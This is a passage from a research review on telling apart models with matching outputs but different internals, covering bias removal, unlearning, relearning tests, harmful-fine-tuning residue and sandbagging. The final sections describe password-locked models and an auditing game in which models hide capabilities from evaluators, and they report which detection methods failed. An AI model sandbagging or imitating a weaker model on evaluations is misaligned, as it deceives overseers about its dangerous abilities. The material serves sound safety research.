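A commenter raised a different objection when Marks presented the problem. The researchers had interpreted the features using general text, which surely contains some male nurses and female professors. If the interpretations depended on such passages, the experiment was closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been about as good for interpreting the features, since anyone could see that a particular feature was active only on female pronouns. Those biographies can't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considered that hypothesis far-fetched. He conceded that such doubts could become serious with larger models and subtler behaviour. His reply is plausible for pronouns, but the published experiment did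 not test it.

The most damaging criticism is that the task was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (SHIFT is the feature-removal method) reports that 10 of the 55 features come from the start of the network, where the model has done little more than look up each word. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6 percent accuracy for profession, while removing only the other 45 gave 84 percent, with 58.5 percent for the worst group. The researchers also tried a much simpler remedy, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies and then training a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. That classifier reached 93.7 percent without any autoencoder.

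Marks accepted that deleting words works as well as removing features here, and was unsure whether removing features would still work on tasks where deleting words fails, since the two may be nearly equivalent in this experiment. However, inspecting the autoencoder's features could expose a bias that no one suspected, whereas a person has to know about a bias before deleting the relevant words.

Separating truth from what intelligent people believe would be much harder. Marks expects that researchers could find and remove the influential features reasonably well but would fail to interpret them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "people would think this true" are active on the same statements wherever people judge correctly, so a researcher reading those statements could not tell the features apart, just as the available data could not distinguish the classifiers. The vault case is more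 hopeful because the bad classifier must depend on the cameras for every input, and a "camera" feature should be easier to recognise.

### Counting parentheses or checking that they nest

One biased classifier can't show how reliably internal evidence predicts behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like `(()())`, and should be accepted. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and should be rejected. A model could therefore succeed with either of two rules. Counting accepts any string with equal numbers of each, while nesting also requires that no parenthesis closes before a partner has opened. New strings such as `)(`, which counting accepts and nesting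 rejects, distinguish the two rules.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). For each combination the researchers trained 15 models with different random seeds. All 270 were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, so any two of them disagreed on at most about 2 percent. On the new strings they differed enormously:

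- 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires.
- 28 rejected at least 90 percent, close to the nesting rule, though only three rejected them all.
- 18 single-layer models followed a rule that the researchers had not planned for, and accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

Most of the remaining models fell between counting and nesting. Changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, sometimes shifted the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

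To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads on familiar strings. An attention head lets one token draw on the activations at earlier tokens, giving each a weight. The researchers recorded these weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. A string is not properly nested if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to any position, as they do after the third symbol of `())(`. The researchers searched for heads whose weights cleanly separated these violating positions from the others in at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds, and called them hierarchical heads.

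Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings, but only 68 percent of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head. No single-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned nesting.

Training settings could explain part of this success, since depth and weight decay affect both the heads and the rule. When Li and colleagues tried to identify nesting models among 120 held-out models, checking for a hierarchical head gave an AUROC of 0.85, but the training settings alone gave 0.95. They then tested on models that all had the same depth and weight decay, a setting the predictor had not been fitted on. The heads still gave 0.73, while the training settings fell to 0.54.

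That fall was almost inevitable, because the models in each test differed only in their seeds and in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The 0.73 is more informative about matched models, because it comes from networks with nearly the same training history and nearly the same answers on the matching set. It is well above chance but far from reliable for judging one particular model. It also averages only six settings, since in the other three all the models fell on the same side.

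### Predictive structure that the rule does not use

Hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule, but not all of them help carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, which erases the pattern, and then giving the models the new strings again. Some heads had always attended more to violating positions, and models with these heads became worse at nesting. Other heads had attended to violating positions only if the string also ended in violation, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Models with this second type became better at nesting, so these heads had been working against the rule even though they were about as good a sign of it as the first type.

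The improvement appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. But the predictions relied on behaviour on familiar strings, and when the researchers sorted heads that way, erasing the pattern tended to make nesting worse for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the second type behaved differently on the two kinds of string. The experiment therefore shows that a sign of a rule can work against the rule, but not that the signs used for prediction usually did.

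The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher studying matched pairs who tested the heads only on the matching set would have concluded that they hardly mattered, even though they had a large effect on the inputs where the models differed.

In a second task, 79 small language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. In 59 of the models, an early attention head attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary, and about 76 percent of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on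 new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40 percent of the other 20 models also favoured it, as did roughly two thirds of all 79, so the head's presence predicted the rule only imperfectly. Disabling the head changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

Li and colleagues conclude that an internal pattern can be useful for prediction even if the model doesn't use it, much as red hair can indicate how a person will respond to a painkiller without causing the response. A detector that relies on such a correlation may fail on models trained differently from the ones researchers studied, because the correlation may not hold in them. Marks and colleagues instead measured what a classifier depends on. This requires only one classifier, but they had to be able to interpret what they found.

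### Checking the prediction afterwards

Because the models matched only on limited data, both groups of researchers could test their claims on other inputs, such as text about male nurses for the biased classifier and strings like `)(` for the transformers. If two networks agree on all inputs, no such test is possible, and a claim that they follow different rules has to rest on internal evidence alone. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends that interpretability research test whether an explanation predicts behaviour on inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. Results so far are modest, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as still a significant challenge for interpretability.

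The check is limited by the range of rules that the researchers consider. The 18 models that classified strings by their first symbol rejected about 55 percent of the new strings, which could easily be mistaken for the result of a half-learned nesting rule. Their actual rule became clear only when Li and colleagues compared answers string by string.

Anyone who has correctly labelled inputs on which two classifiers disagree can use them to choose between the classifiers, without a detector that looks inside. Researchers use the held-back inputs to validate a method that they then hope to apply where no such inputs exist, for instance to statements that no human can judge. Success with gendered pronouns is weak evidence that a method will work in those cases.

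When two models differ in what they know, the later check is the prompt or further training that brings the knowledge out. Researchers should set this check aside before they build the detector, so that they can't tune the detector to the check's result.

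## Models that answer as if they had never learned something

Developers may want a trained model to unlearn part of its training data because a person has asked them to delete private records, or because the data taught the model something dangerous. The natural standard for judging the result is a never-exposed model, which is trained without that data. It is also a natural control, because the unlearned model answers as if it had never had the knowledge either, although it once did.

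In practice, unlearned models rarely match never-exposed models well. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of the unwanted answers, but researchers don't know how low it should go unless they know how a never-exposed model would answer. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem. The first half of their solution is oracle matching, which fine-tunes the trained model to reproduce the outputs of a never-exposed model (an "oracle" in this literature) on both the data to be forgotten and the rest. They tested this on image classifiers and judged success by outputs, so their results don't show what remains inside the network.

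### Copying a model that never saw Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training small language models of about 100 million weights from scratch. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean, and a never-exposed model with the same architecture on a billion tokens of English alone.

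The never-exposed model then became the teacher of two students. The pretrained student started from the weights of the model trained on both languages, while the fresh student started from random weights. Both learned to reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities on an equal mix of English and Korean text, with KL divergence as the training loss. The pretrained student therefore had to replace its good predictions of Korean with the poor ones of a model that had never been trained on it.

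Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using models of about 300 million weights. They aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The problems were written both as equations and as short stories about marbles and cookies. The never-exposed model trained for the same 1,000 steps as the other model, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division.

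In both experiments, both students' divergence from the teacher fell towards zero. This is probably the closest published match in full output probabilities between language models that differ in what they once learned. Ordinary unlearning methods produce a much worse match. When Lee and colleagues used a common one, which raises the loss on Korean while holding down the loss on English, the Korean loss went from 3.5 nats per token to as much as 35. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model was far worse at predicting Korean than a model that had learned nothing.

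Lee and colleagues plot the divergence but don't give its final value. Any remaining divergence matters because it adds up over tokens. Suppose 0.01 nats per token were left. A test for telling student from teacher by a single token could have a hit rate at most 7 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. With a 100-token passage, the limit would be 71 points. The students may therefore match the teacher almost perfectly on each token and still be distinguishable over a page of text.

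The matching set is another limit, because it consists of text like the training mix. Matching on a narrow set can fail when the wording changes, as Yang and Yeung (2026) show in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught invented facts to nine small open models, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with models never exposed to the facts. Some unlearned versions closely matched the never-exposed models on the phrasings used in training, but when the wording changed, they still predicted the facts better, by 2.82 nats on average. The problem is probably smaller for Lee and colleagues, who matched on ordinary prose, which is far more varied than a few fixed phrasings.

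Yang and Yeung also retrained their never-exposed models and found that predictions for individual facts changed by at most 0.93 nats in nine cases out of ten. A never-exposed model is therefore only one of many possible ones. The students in Lee's experiment copied a particular never-exposed model, including its quirks, so they match it more closely than two independently trained models would match each other.

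### The relearning test

Lee and colleagues then gave the teacher and both students the same further training on Korean, for 500 steps and about 8 million tokens. They measured the loss on held-out Korean text every five steps. Because the speed of learning depends on the learning rate, they tried ten rates for each model and recorded the best result at each step, as someone determined to recover the ability would.

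The pretrained student's loss dropped quickly, while the fresh student's and the teacher's fell much more slowly and stayed close together. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy when they trained the arithmetic models on multiplication and division. The pretrained student was ahead at every learning rate.

| Model | Starting weights | Had learned to predict Korean | Learned from the teacher's outputs | Relearning |
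|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | random | no | (it is the teacher) | slow |
| Fresh student | random | no | yes | slow |
| Pretrained student | trained on English and Korean | yes | yes | fast |

The two students were trained on the same Korean text to copy the same outputs, but the fresh student still relearned slowly. They differ only in their starting weights, so the starting weights must explain the gap between them. With only the teacher as a control, the result would have at least two uninteresting explanations: the pretrained student had been trained on Korean text during distillation and the teacher had not, or distillation might leave any network easy to retrain. The teacher was also slow despite a full course of English training, so pretraining in English is not enough to produce the head start.

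However, starting weights can contain more than knowledge of Korean. The pretrained student had received more training than the fresh one, and a network that has learned two languages may learn any further language more easily. Researchers could check this by teaching all three models something none of them had been trained on, such as Finnish. If the pretrained student were again the fastest, part of its lead in Korean would be due to faster learning in general.

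"Knowledge" may also be the wrong word for what survived in the pretrained student. Some hidden abilities return when a user types a password, so the model can use them without any change to its weights. But Lee and colleagues recovered the Korean by changing the weights. What survived may therefore only help the student relearn Korean faster, without affecting its answers to any prompt.

### Weights between the two students

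A student can also start somewhere between the old weights and random ones. Lee and colleagues built such students by mixing the two:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · β · N.

Here θ_old is the weights of a model after ordinary unlearning, N is a set of random weights, α sets how far the mixture moves from the old weights, and β scales the noise. The student keeps its old weights when α = 0, like the pretrained student, and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1, like the fresh one. After adding the noise, the researchers distilled the unlearned model's outputs into the damaged network until it had recovered 95 percent of its performance on the ability they wanted to keep, or had gone through the training data once.

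Students with more noise relearned more slowly and took longer to repair. In the Korean experiment, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the noise and was already noticeable at α = 0.2. In arithmetic, worthwhile gains in resistance began at about α = 0.55. The outputs match less closely than in the main experiment because the teacher was an unlearned model and the stopping rule measured only the retained ability. Still, a series of students like this would be a useful test of a detector of hidden knowledge. The detector's score should fall steadily as α rises, while the outputs stay much the same.

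### How one update can separate matched models

Two models that give identical outputs can respond differently to identical training. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that this can happen after a single training step, even if only the output layer changes.

Let h(x) be the activations that feed the output layer. Suppose training on one example, x₁, calls for a correction in the direction −g. Two models with the same outputs have the same error on x₁ and therefore the same g. A step of size η then changes the output on any input x₂ by

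−η · (h(x₁) · h(x₂)) · g,

where the product in brackets is a dot product, and therefore an entry in the model's similarity matrix. Dolgova and colleagues show that if one adds up the squared disagreements after a step on each example in turn, scaled for step size and error, the total is exactly the squared difference between the two similarity matrices.

In the pair of two-layer linear networks described earlier, the hidden activity for the two inputs was (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original and (2, 1) and (1, 1) in the transformed version. With a step size of 0.1, training the output layer on the first input has these effects, in multiples of the correction −g:

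| | Change on the first input | Change on the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.1 | 0 |
| Transformed network | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The transformed network learns five times as fast in its first step, and some of what it learns transfers to the other input. As with the skull networks, the two diverge under further training although neither has any hidden knowledge, so fast relearning alone does not show that a network has retained hidden knowledge.

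Results from image generators support this caution. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned generators with retrained ones after 50 further updates on the forgotten category. Every unlearned model relearned less than the retrained control on a dataset of handwritten digits, but more than the control on a dataset of celebrity faces. Relearning speed therefore can't be a direct measure of leftover knowledge, because the digit models could not have known less about the category than a model that had never learned it.

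The results for the fresh student in Lee's experiments partly address this worry. The fresh student and the teacher were trained differently, so their internals presumably differed, yet they relearned at almost the same rate. Ordinary variation in relearning speed between networks therefore looks small compared with the pretrained student's lead. The Finnish test would make the case stronger.

### Whether a probe would find what is left

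A relearning test updates the whole network, so it doesn't show which layers help the pretrained student relearn Korean faster. It also doesn't show whether a probe could have detected any trace of Korean in the activations before the extra training. Lee and colleagues measured relearning but did not probe their students.

In theory, a probe might or might not find a difference between such a model and one that never learned the material. The theorem that Nielsen and colleagues discuss rules out a difference for linear probes only at the final layer, and only if the outputs match exactly. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that hidden units with outgoing weights of zero, as in the earlier linear example, could preserve everything a model held before unlearning without changing any output. A probe would find all of it, but gradient descent needn't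 produce anything like this arrangement.

A probe's score on an unlearned model should be compared with its score on a model that never saw the forgotten material, rather than with zero. A probe can often recover the forgotten material from the never-exposed model too, because the material resembles things that model was trained on. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives an example with image classifiers made to forget one of ten categories. A linear probe recovered the forgotten category with 98.2 percent accuracy in the original model and 45.1 percent in a model retrained without it. In four unlearned models whose answers almost never named the category, the probe scored between 70 and 83 percent. Only the part of those scores above about 45 percent is evidence that the unlearned models kept information about the category.

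In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested probes and relearning together on language models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. The never-exposed controls learned everything except the birthplaces of 48 people. A second group learned all the facts and then underwent unlearning with their lower layers frozen. The activations in those frozen layers were exactly those of a model that knows the facts, so the information was certainly there.

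Accuracy on the questions hardly separated the frozen models from the controls (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Linear probes separated them quite well (0.81 to 0.91), as did the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to see which words they make most likely. Relearning also worked (0.65 to 0.80). Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and compared the improvement on the other half with the improvement after training on people none of the models had been trained on. This design is stricter than Lee's because it partly corrects for how quickly a model learns in general.

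The results were different for unlearning methods that can alter the internals:

| Kind of model | Probe AUROC against the control | Relearning AUROC against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers frozen | 0.81–0.91 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO), all layers trained | 0.52–0.62 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU), Qwen only | 0.50–0.54 | 0.82 |

NPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers, and RMU pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it processes the material it is meant to forget. Kaleem concludes that both methods can erase what a probe detects and leave behind whatever makes relearning fast. The RMU result clearly supports this but comes from a single run. For NPO the two columns overlap, and the argument depends more on the average gain in accuracy. On Qwen, that gain was 70 to 84 percent of the way from the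 never-exposed control's gain to that of the model that still knew the facts. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one of the three never-exposed controls, so we don't know how much relearning varies between them.

Lee's pretrained student had all its layers trained, as the NPO models did, so a linear probe could quite possibly miss what the relearning test detected. But Kaleem's models are an imperfect guide because they match the controls only in accuracy. GPT-2's never-exposed control gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while the unlearned versions went as low as −46. Those log-probabilities would usually be enough to tell the models apart without examining their internals.

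### Never-exposed models of 6.9 billion weights

Models with 100 million weights have few capabilities that anyone would want to hide. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained never-exposed models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted openly released models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. A filter removed any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, about 8 percent of the main training data. For one version, the researchers used a second, finer filter in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. They compared the filtered models with a model trained on unfiltered data, with the same architecture and number of training tokens.

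O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that might be used in such weapons. Low scores can have causes other than missing knowledge, and the researchers checked several.

The researchers first removed questions that could be guessed from the answer options. Three other language models got 50 to 55 percent of the test right when shown only the four options. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly and kept the other 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.55 percent and the model with the finer filter scored 33.87 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

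The filter might also have removed quiz-like documents and left the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To test this, the researchers trained both models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, filtered in the same way.

| Model | Before the extra practice | After the extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% |
| Filtered | 33.87% | 35.83% |
| Gap | 9.68 points | 9.79 points |

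Both improved by about two points and the gap stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap. In a further test, the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models then did well, so they could evidently understand the subject and use information they were given, but lacked the facts. Their ignorance was partial, since they still scored about nine points above chance on the filtered questions. But they fell to about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

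The filtered models also resisted relearning for much longer than Lee's test lasted. They withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on relevant scientific papers, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

One comparison in *Deep Ignorance* comes close to an output-matched pair. The researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. Its scores on the biology tests fell to about the same level as the filtered models'. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model's knowledge soon came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

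In one respect, this is a cleaner test than relearning Korean by reading Korean. The filtered models learned nothing useful for the test from the Wikipedia text, so the circuit-broken model must already have had the knowledge in its weights. Before that training, though, the models matched only in overall score. The circuit-broken model did a little better than the filtered ones at avoiding correct multiple-choice answers and a little worse when judging answers one at a time, so their replies differed.

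O'Brien and colleagues leave open what ignorance looks like inside a network and have released their models so that others can study it. Anyone who wants to test a detector on them would first have to make the models' outputs match, perhaps by distillation, as Lee did. They would also have to account for the filter having removed a good deal of harmless biology, because a detector might respond to that missing knowledge instead.

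### The same refusals after different training

An informed model and a never-exposed one differ in which facts they were trained on. The models in *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) differ instead in whether they were once trained to give harmful answers.

The researchers trained Qwen1.5 models of three sizes on replies to 1,000 dangerous requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. Models on the direct path trained only on the safe replies. Models on the exposed path trained on the harmful replies first, then received the same safety training in the same order. The researchers trained three models on each path at each size.

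After safety training, both kinds of model refused almost all harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested them on 320 such requests from a standard benchmark, or 960 over three runs. The direct models gave 2, 2 and 1 harmful replies at the three sizes, and the exposed models gave 4, 0 and 0. The two kinds of model therefore match closely in refusal rate, but not in wording, let alone in probabilities.

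The researchers examined the internal activations with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens uses ordinary text to estimate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer. It then uses that estimate to convert the activations into a ranked list of words. The researchers took the top 20 words at each layer and at four places in the reply: the first word, and the points 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through. A second language model, which wasn't told where the words came from, counted those that were relevant to the request and named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The 800 requests covered eight categories of harm, including physical violence, privacy abuse and financial crime.

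The exposed models had more such words at all three sizes, but the difference was small. Averaged over the eight categories and the middle-to-late layers, it was about 0.07 words per list of 20 in the smallest model, 0.11 in the middle one and 0.07 in the largest. That is one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. In the largest model, the difference was reversed in two of the eight categories.

The difference was close to zero in the first layer and grew with depth. It peaked at 0.255 words near the middle layers of the 4-billion-weight model, and nearer the output in the other two models. This makes some sense, because the first layers mostly process the words of the request and later ones prepare the reply.

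The effect of position is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report the average over the four positions in the reply, and each model was processing its own reply. A refusal that names the crime would tend to bring related words into the list, while "I can't help with that" might not. If exposed models refuse in more specific terms, the lens could be detecting a difference in the visible text. Running both models on the same refusal text would rule out this explanation.

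The size of the effect also depends on the lens used to measure it, though its direction was fairly stable. In one run at each model size, the researchers replaced the Jacobian lens with the simpler logit lens. The difference shrank to 0.05 and 0.04 words in the larger models and vanished in the smallest. When they used a single Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model, for both paths, the difference grew to 0.14, 0.30 and 0.24 words.

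### The same harmful update, and what it reveals

Yang and colleagues then trained every model on harmful replies again, with the same examples in the same order. The table shows the percentage of benchmark requests that drew a harmful reply, first for the direct model and then for the exposed model.

| Model size | Before | After 200 examples | After 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.2 / 0.4 | 18.5 / 25.4 | 22.9 / 30.1 |
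| 4 billion | 0.2 / 0.0 | 32.9 / 44.8 | 43.6 / 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.1 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 47.3 | 49.5 / 54.4 |

After 200 examples, the exposed models had risen further from their starting points by 6.7, 12.1 and 4.1 percentage points. The gap at 4 billion weights is large compared with the variation between runs, but it had disappeared by 800 examples. At 7 billion weights, individual runs varied by seven or eight points, so a four-point gap is weak evidence by itself.

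The training schedule makes a lasting trace unsurprising. On the exposed path, the harmful phase made 250 updates to the weights (1,000 examples in batches of 4), while the safety phase that followed made only about 16 (1,000 examples in batches of 64). The later update on this path also used the same 1,000 pairs of replies, which the exposed models had already been trained on. The benchmark requests were different, so familiarity with particular examples can't explain the whole effect there.

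Most of the evidence suggests that the first exposure made these models readier to comply rather than giving them new knowledge. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, which must already have contained a lot about the eight categories. The direct models had never trained on a harmful reply, yet 200 examples were enough to make them comply with 19 to 43 percent of the benchmark requests. So few examples can hardly have taught them how to do all those things. The words the lens counted were mostly ordinary vocabulary, and a higher count means that the model is closer to outputting such a word, not that it has learned what the word means.

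O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction in their speculative explanation of why filtering training data works in some cases and not in others. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that is never trained on those documents doesn't learn the facts. A tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and other teams have found that removing examples of it from the training data can even make a model less robust. On O'Brien and colleagues' account, DangerLens would belong with the tendencies.

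The harmful replies contained some information, so the experiment can't rule out that the model learned a little from them. To test this, researchers could train a third model on replies that agree to the dangerous requests but contain nothing useful, then give it the same safety training. If that model returned to harmful behaviour as quickly as the exposed one, and the lens revealed as many dangerous words in it, readiness to comply would be enough to explain both results.

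## Models that hide an ability and models that lack it

The DangerLens models could probably all have written harmful replies, but they differed in how readily they did so. With sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the problem is different because two models do equally badly on a test even though one of them could do better. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and choose safeguards partly based on the scores, so a model that sandbags might be released with too few safeguards. The natural control is a weaker model that gets the same score while performing as well as it can.

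Sometimes the score alone reveals sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a test from forensic psychology. Someone who can't answer multiple-choice questions will still guess right at the chance rate, so a person who does significantly worse must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get ten or fewer right less than once in 7,000 attempts. But small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Always choosing option A, for example, gives a score near chance.

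A model that imitates a weaker one is harder to catch, because weak models also get some questions right. The imitator may match the weaker model's score without giving the same answers. In a 2024 project listed by MATS, a research training programme, researchers got models to aim for a particular score, but had only "mediocre success" making one mimic a weaker model's answers.

### Password-locked models

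Researchers studying hidden abilities need models known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can confirm that the ability is there by using the password. Anyone without the password is in the same position as an evaluator testing a model that deliberately underperforms.

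By their definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as a translation test that includes a dictionary, doesn't count.

They then tried to recover the ability without the password, by fine-tuning the locked models on correct answers.

| Task | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|
| Writing computer code | Most of the hidden performance, often from a single example |
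| Mathematics problems | Most of the hidden performance, often from a single example |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Quick improvement, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions | Most of the hidden performance, from a few hundred examples |
| Applying a sequence of simple functions (a toy task) | Recovery in every case, but models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by fine-tuning |

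The gap in the third task closed when the examples came from the same source as the strong answers used to build the locked model. Examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability. When the researchers had no good examples, they could often recover the ability by rewarding correct answers, but only if the locked model already got some answers right. The mathematics model that imitated a very weak model almost never did, so there was little to reward.

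Comparison with the weak model gives a rough indication of whether the examples recovered an ability or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues had already trained the weak model to imitate strong answers on a tenth of the problems (about 380 for code) so that it would at least attempt the task. It stayed weak, while the locked code model regained most of its ability from one or two examples. This resembles the relearning test, though the two models didn't receive identical training. Small gains prove little, however, since locked models improved slightly on two of four tasks when the researchers fine-tuned them on the weak model's own answers.

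Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which naturally hidden abilities may differ from password-locked ones:

- The internal computation may differ. A password lock can be a simple rule, while a natural case may depend on context in complicated ways.
- A real model may never show the ability during training, which would leave nothing to reward.
- The ability may be less "salient". A locked model has practised its strong answers in training, so a few examples may bring them back unusually easily.

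They also note that password-locked models can test only for abilities that a prompt could bring out, and that their study did not cover developers who deliberately hide abilities from auditors. In a talk about the work, Krasheninnikov (2024), one of the researchers, treated the results as moderate evidence against successful sandbagging where good examples exist, and as weaker evidence where evaluators can only judge the model's answers.

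### The 2025 auditing game

Recovering an ability is easier than deciding whether a model was hiding one, because ordinary models also improve with training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether deliberate hiding, or sandbagging, can be detected. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

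Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password. Benign models could not score more than 5 points below the model they came from on any test in the game. The blue team had 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, then another 80 with training allowed. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be benign, but not with the other four. The last two columns give the blue team's stated probability that the model was sandbagging.

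| Model | Built from | What it did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Sandbagged on hacking challenges; overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral-Small | Benign; same odd habits as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Mistral-Large | Benign; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
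| Yew | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Benign; had 300 extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its figures may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 percent on every sandbagger to win.

Cedar and Yew come closest to an output-matched pair. The red team trained Cedar to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and Yew computes exactly the same function as that model. The blue team suspected Yew, which was truly weak, and cleared Cedar, which was strong. It had expected models more capable than the reference, so ordinary failures in Yew, such as repeating commands that had already failed, looked suspicious.

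The match was loose, though, even in overall score (percent correct, or percent of games won or drawn):

| Test | Cedar | Cedar with password | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 75 | 90 | 61 |
| Writing code | 44 | 48 | 39 |
| Hacking challenges | 31 | 58 | 21 |
| Difficult science questions | 37 | 45 | 30 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 97 |

On four tests, Cedar scored 5 to 14 points higher than the model it imitated. At tic-tac-toe, which a faithful copy would have played almost perfectly, it scored 38 points lower. Still, a poor tic-tac-toe score was not evidence of sandbagging, because the model that Maple came from scored only 4 percent without any tampering.

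### How the detection methods did

The AI Security Institute counts ten methods in all. The researchers tried the last three in the table only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, partly with automated tools | Missed Cedar, raised some suspicion of Oak, and often flagged benign models |
| Trying different system prompts | Oak gained 8 points on hacking, but some benign models gained more than Cedar |
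| Having the model predict the user's next message, in case it voiced suspicion | No more incriminating for sandbaggers than for benign models |
| Deception probes | Raised scores on Cedar, no useful signal on Oak, and false alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test | Recovered full performance in both sandbaggers, but some benign models also improved |
| Fine-tuning on one example from another test | Worked on Cedar and failed on Oak |
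| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement in any model |
| Probes trained on sandbagging | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Slightly larger gains on sandbagged tests, but too inconsistent to rely on |
| Inspecting sparse autoencoder features | Some suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, but also one in the original Llama model |

Fine-tuning on one example was the most useful method, and it convinced the blue team about Cedar. The team ran out of time to try it on Yew or on the hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the gain from fine-tuning doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Fine-tuning also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the reference model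 gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks.

The deception probes are the most relevant result for interpretability. The blue team trained them on each model's activations while it played an honest or a dishonest character, then applied them to its test answers. Cedar's probe scores were higher than the reference model's on many tests. That could reflect any difference between an 8-billion-parameter model and one nearly nine times larger, so Taylor and colleagues made two more comparisons after the game. Cedar's scores were also higher than those of the original Llama-3.3-70B, and higher without the password than with it. The difference remained when they accounted for whether each answer was right.

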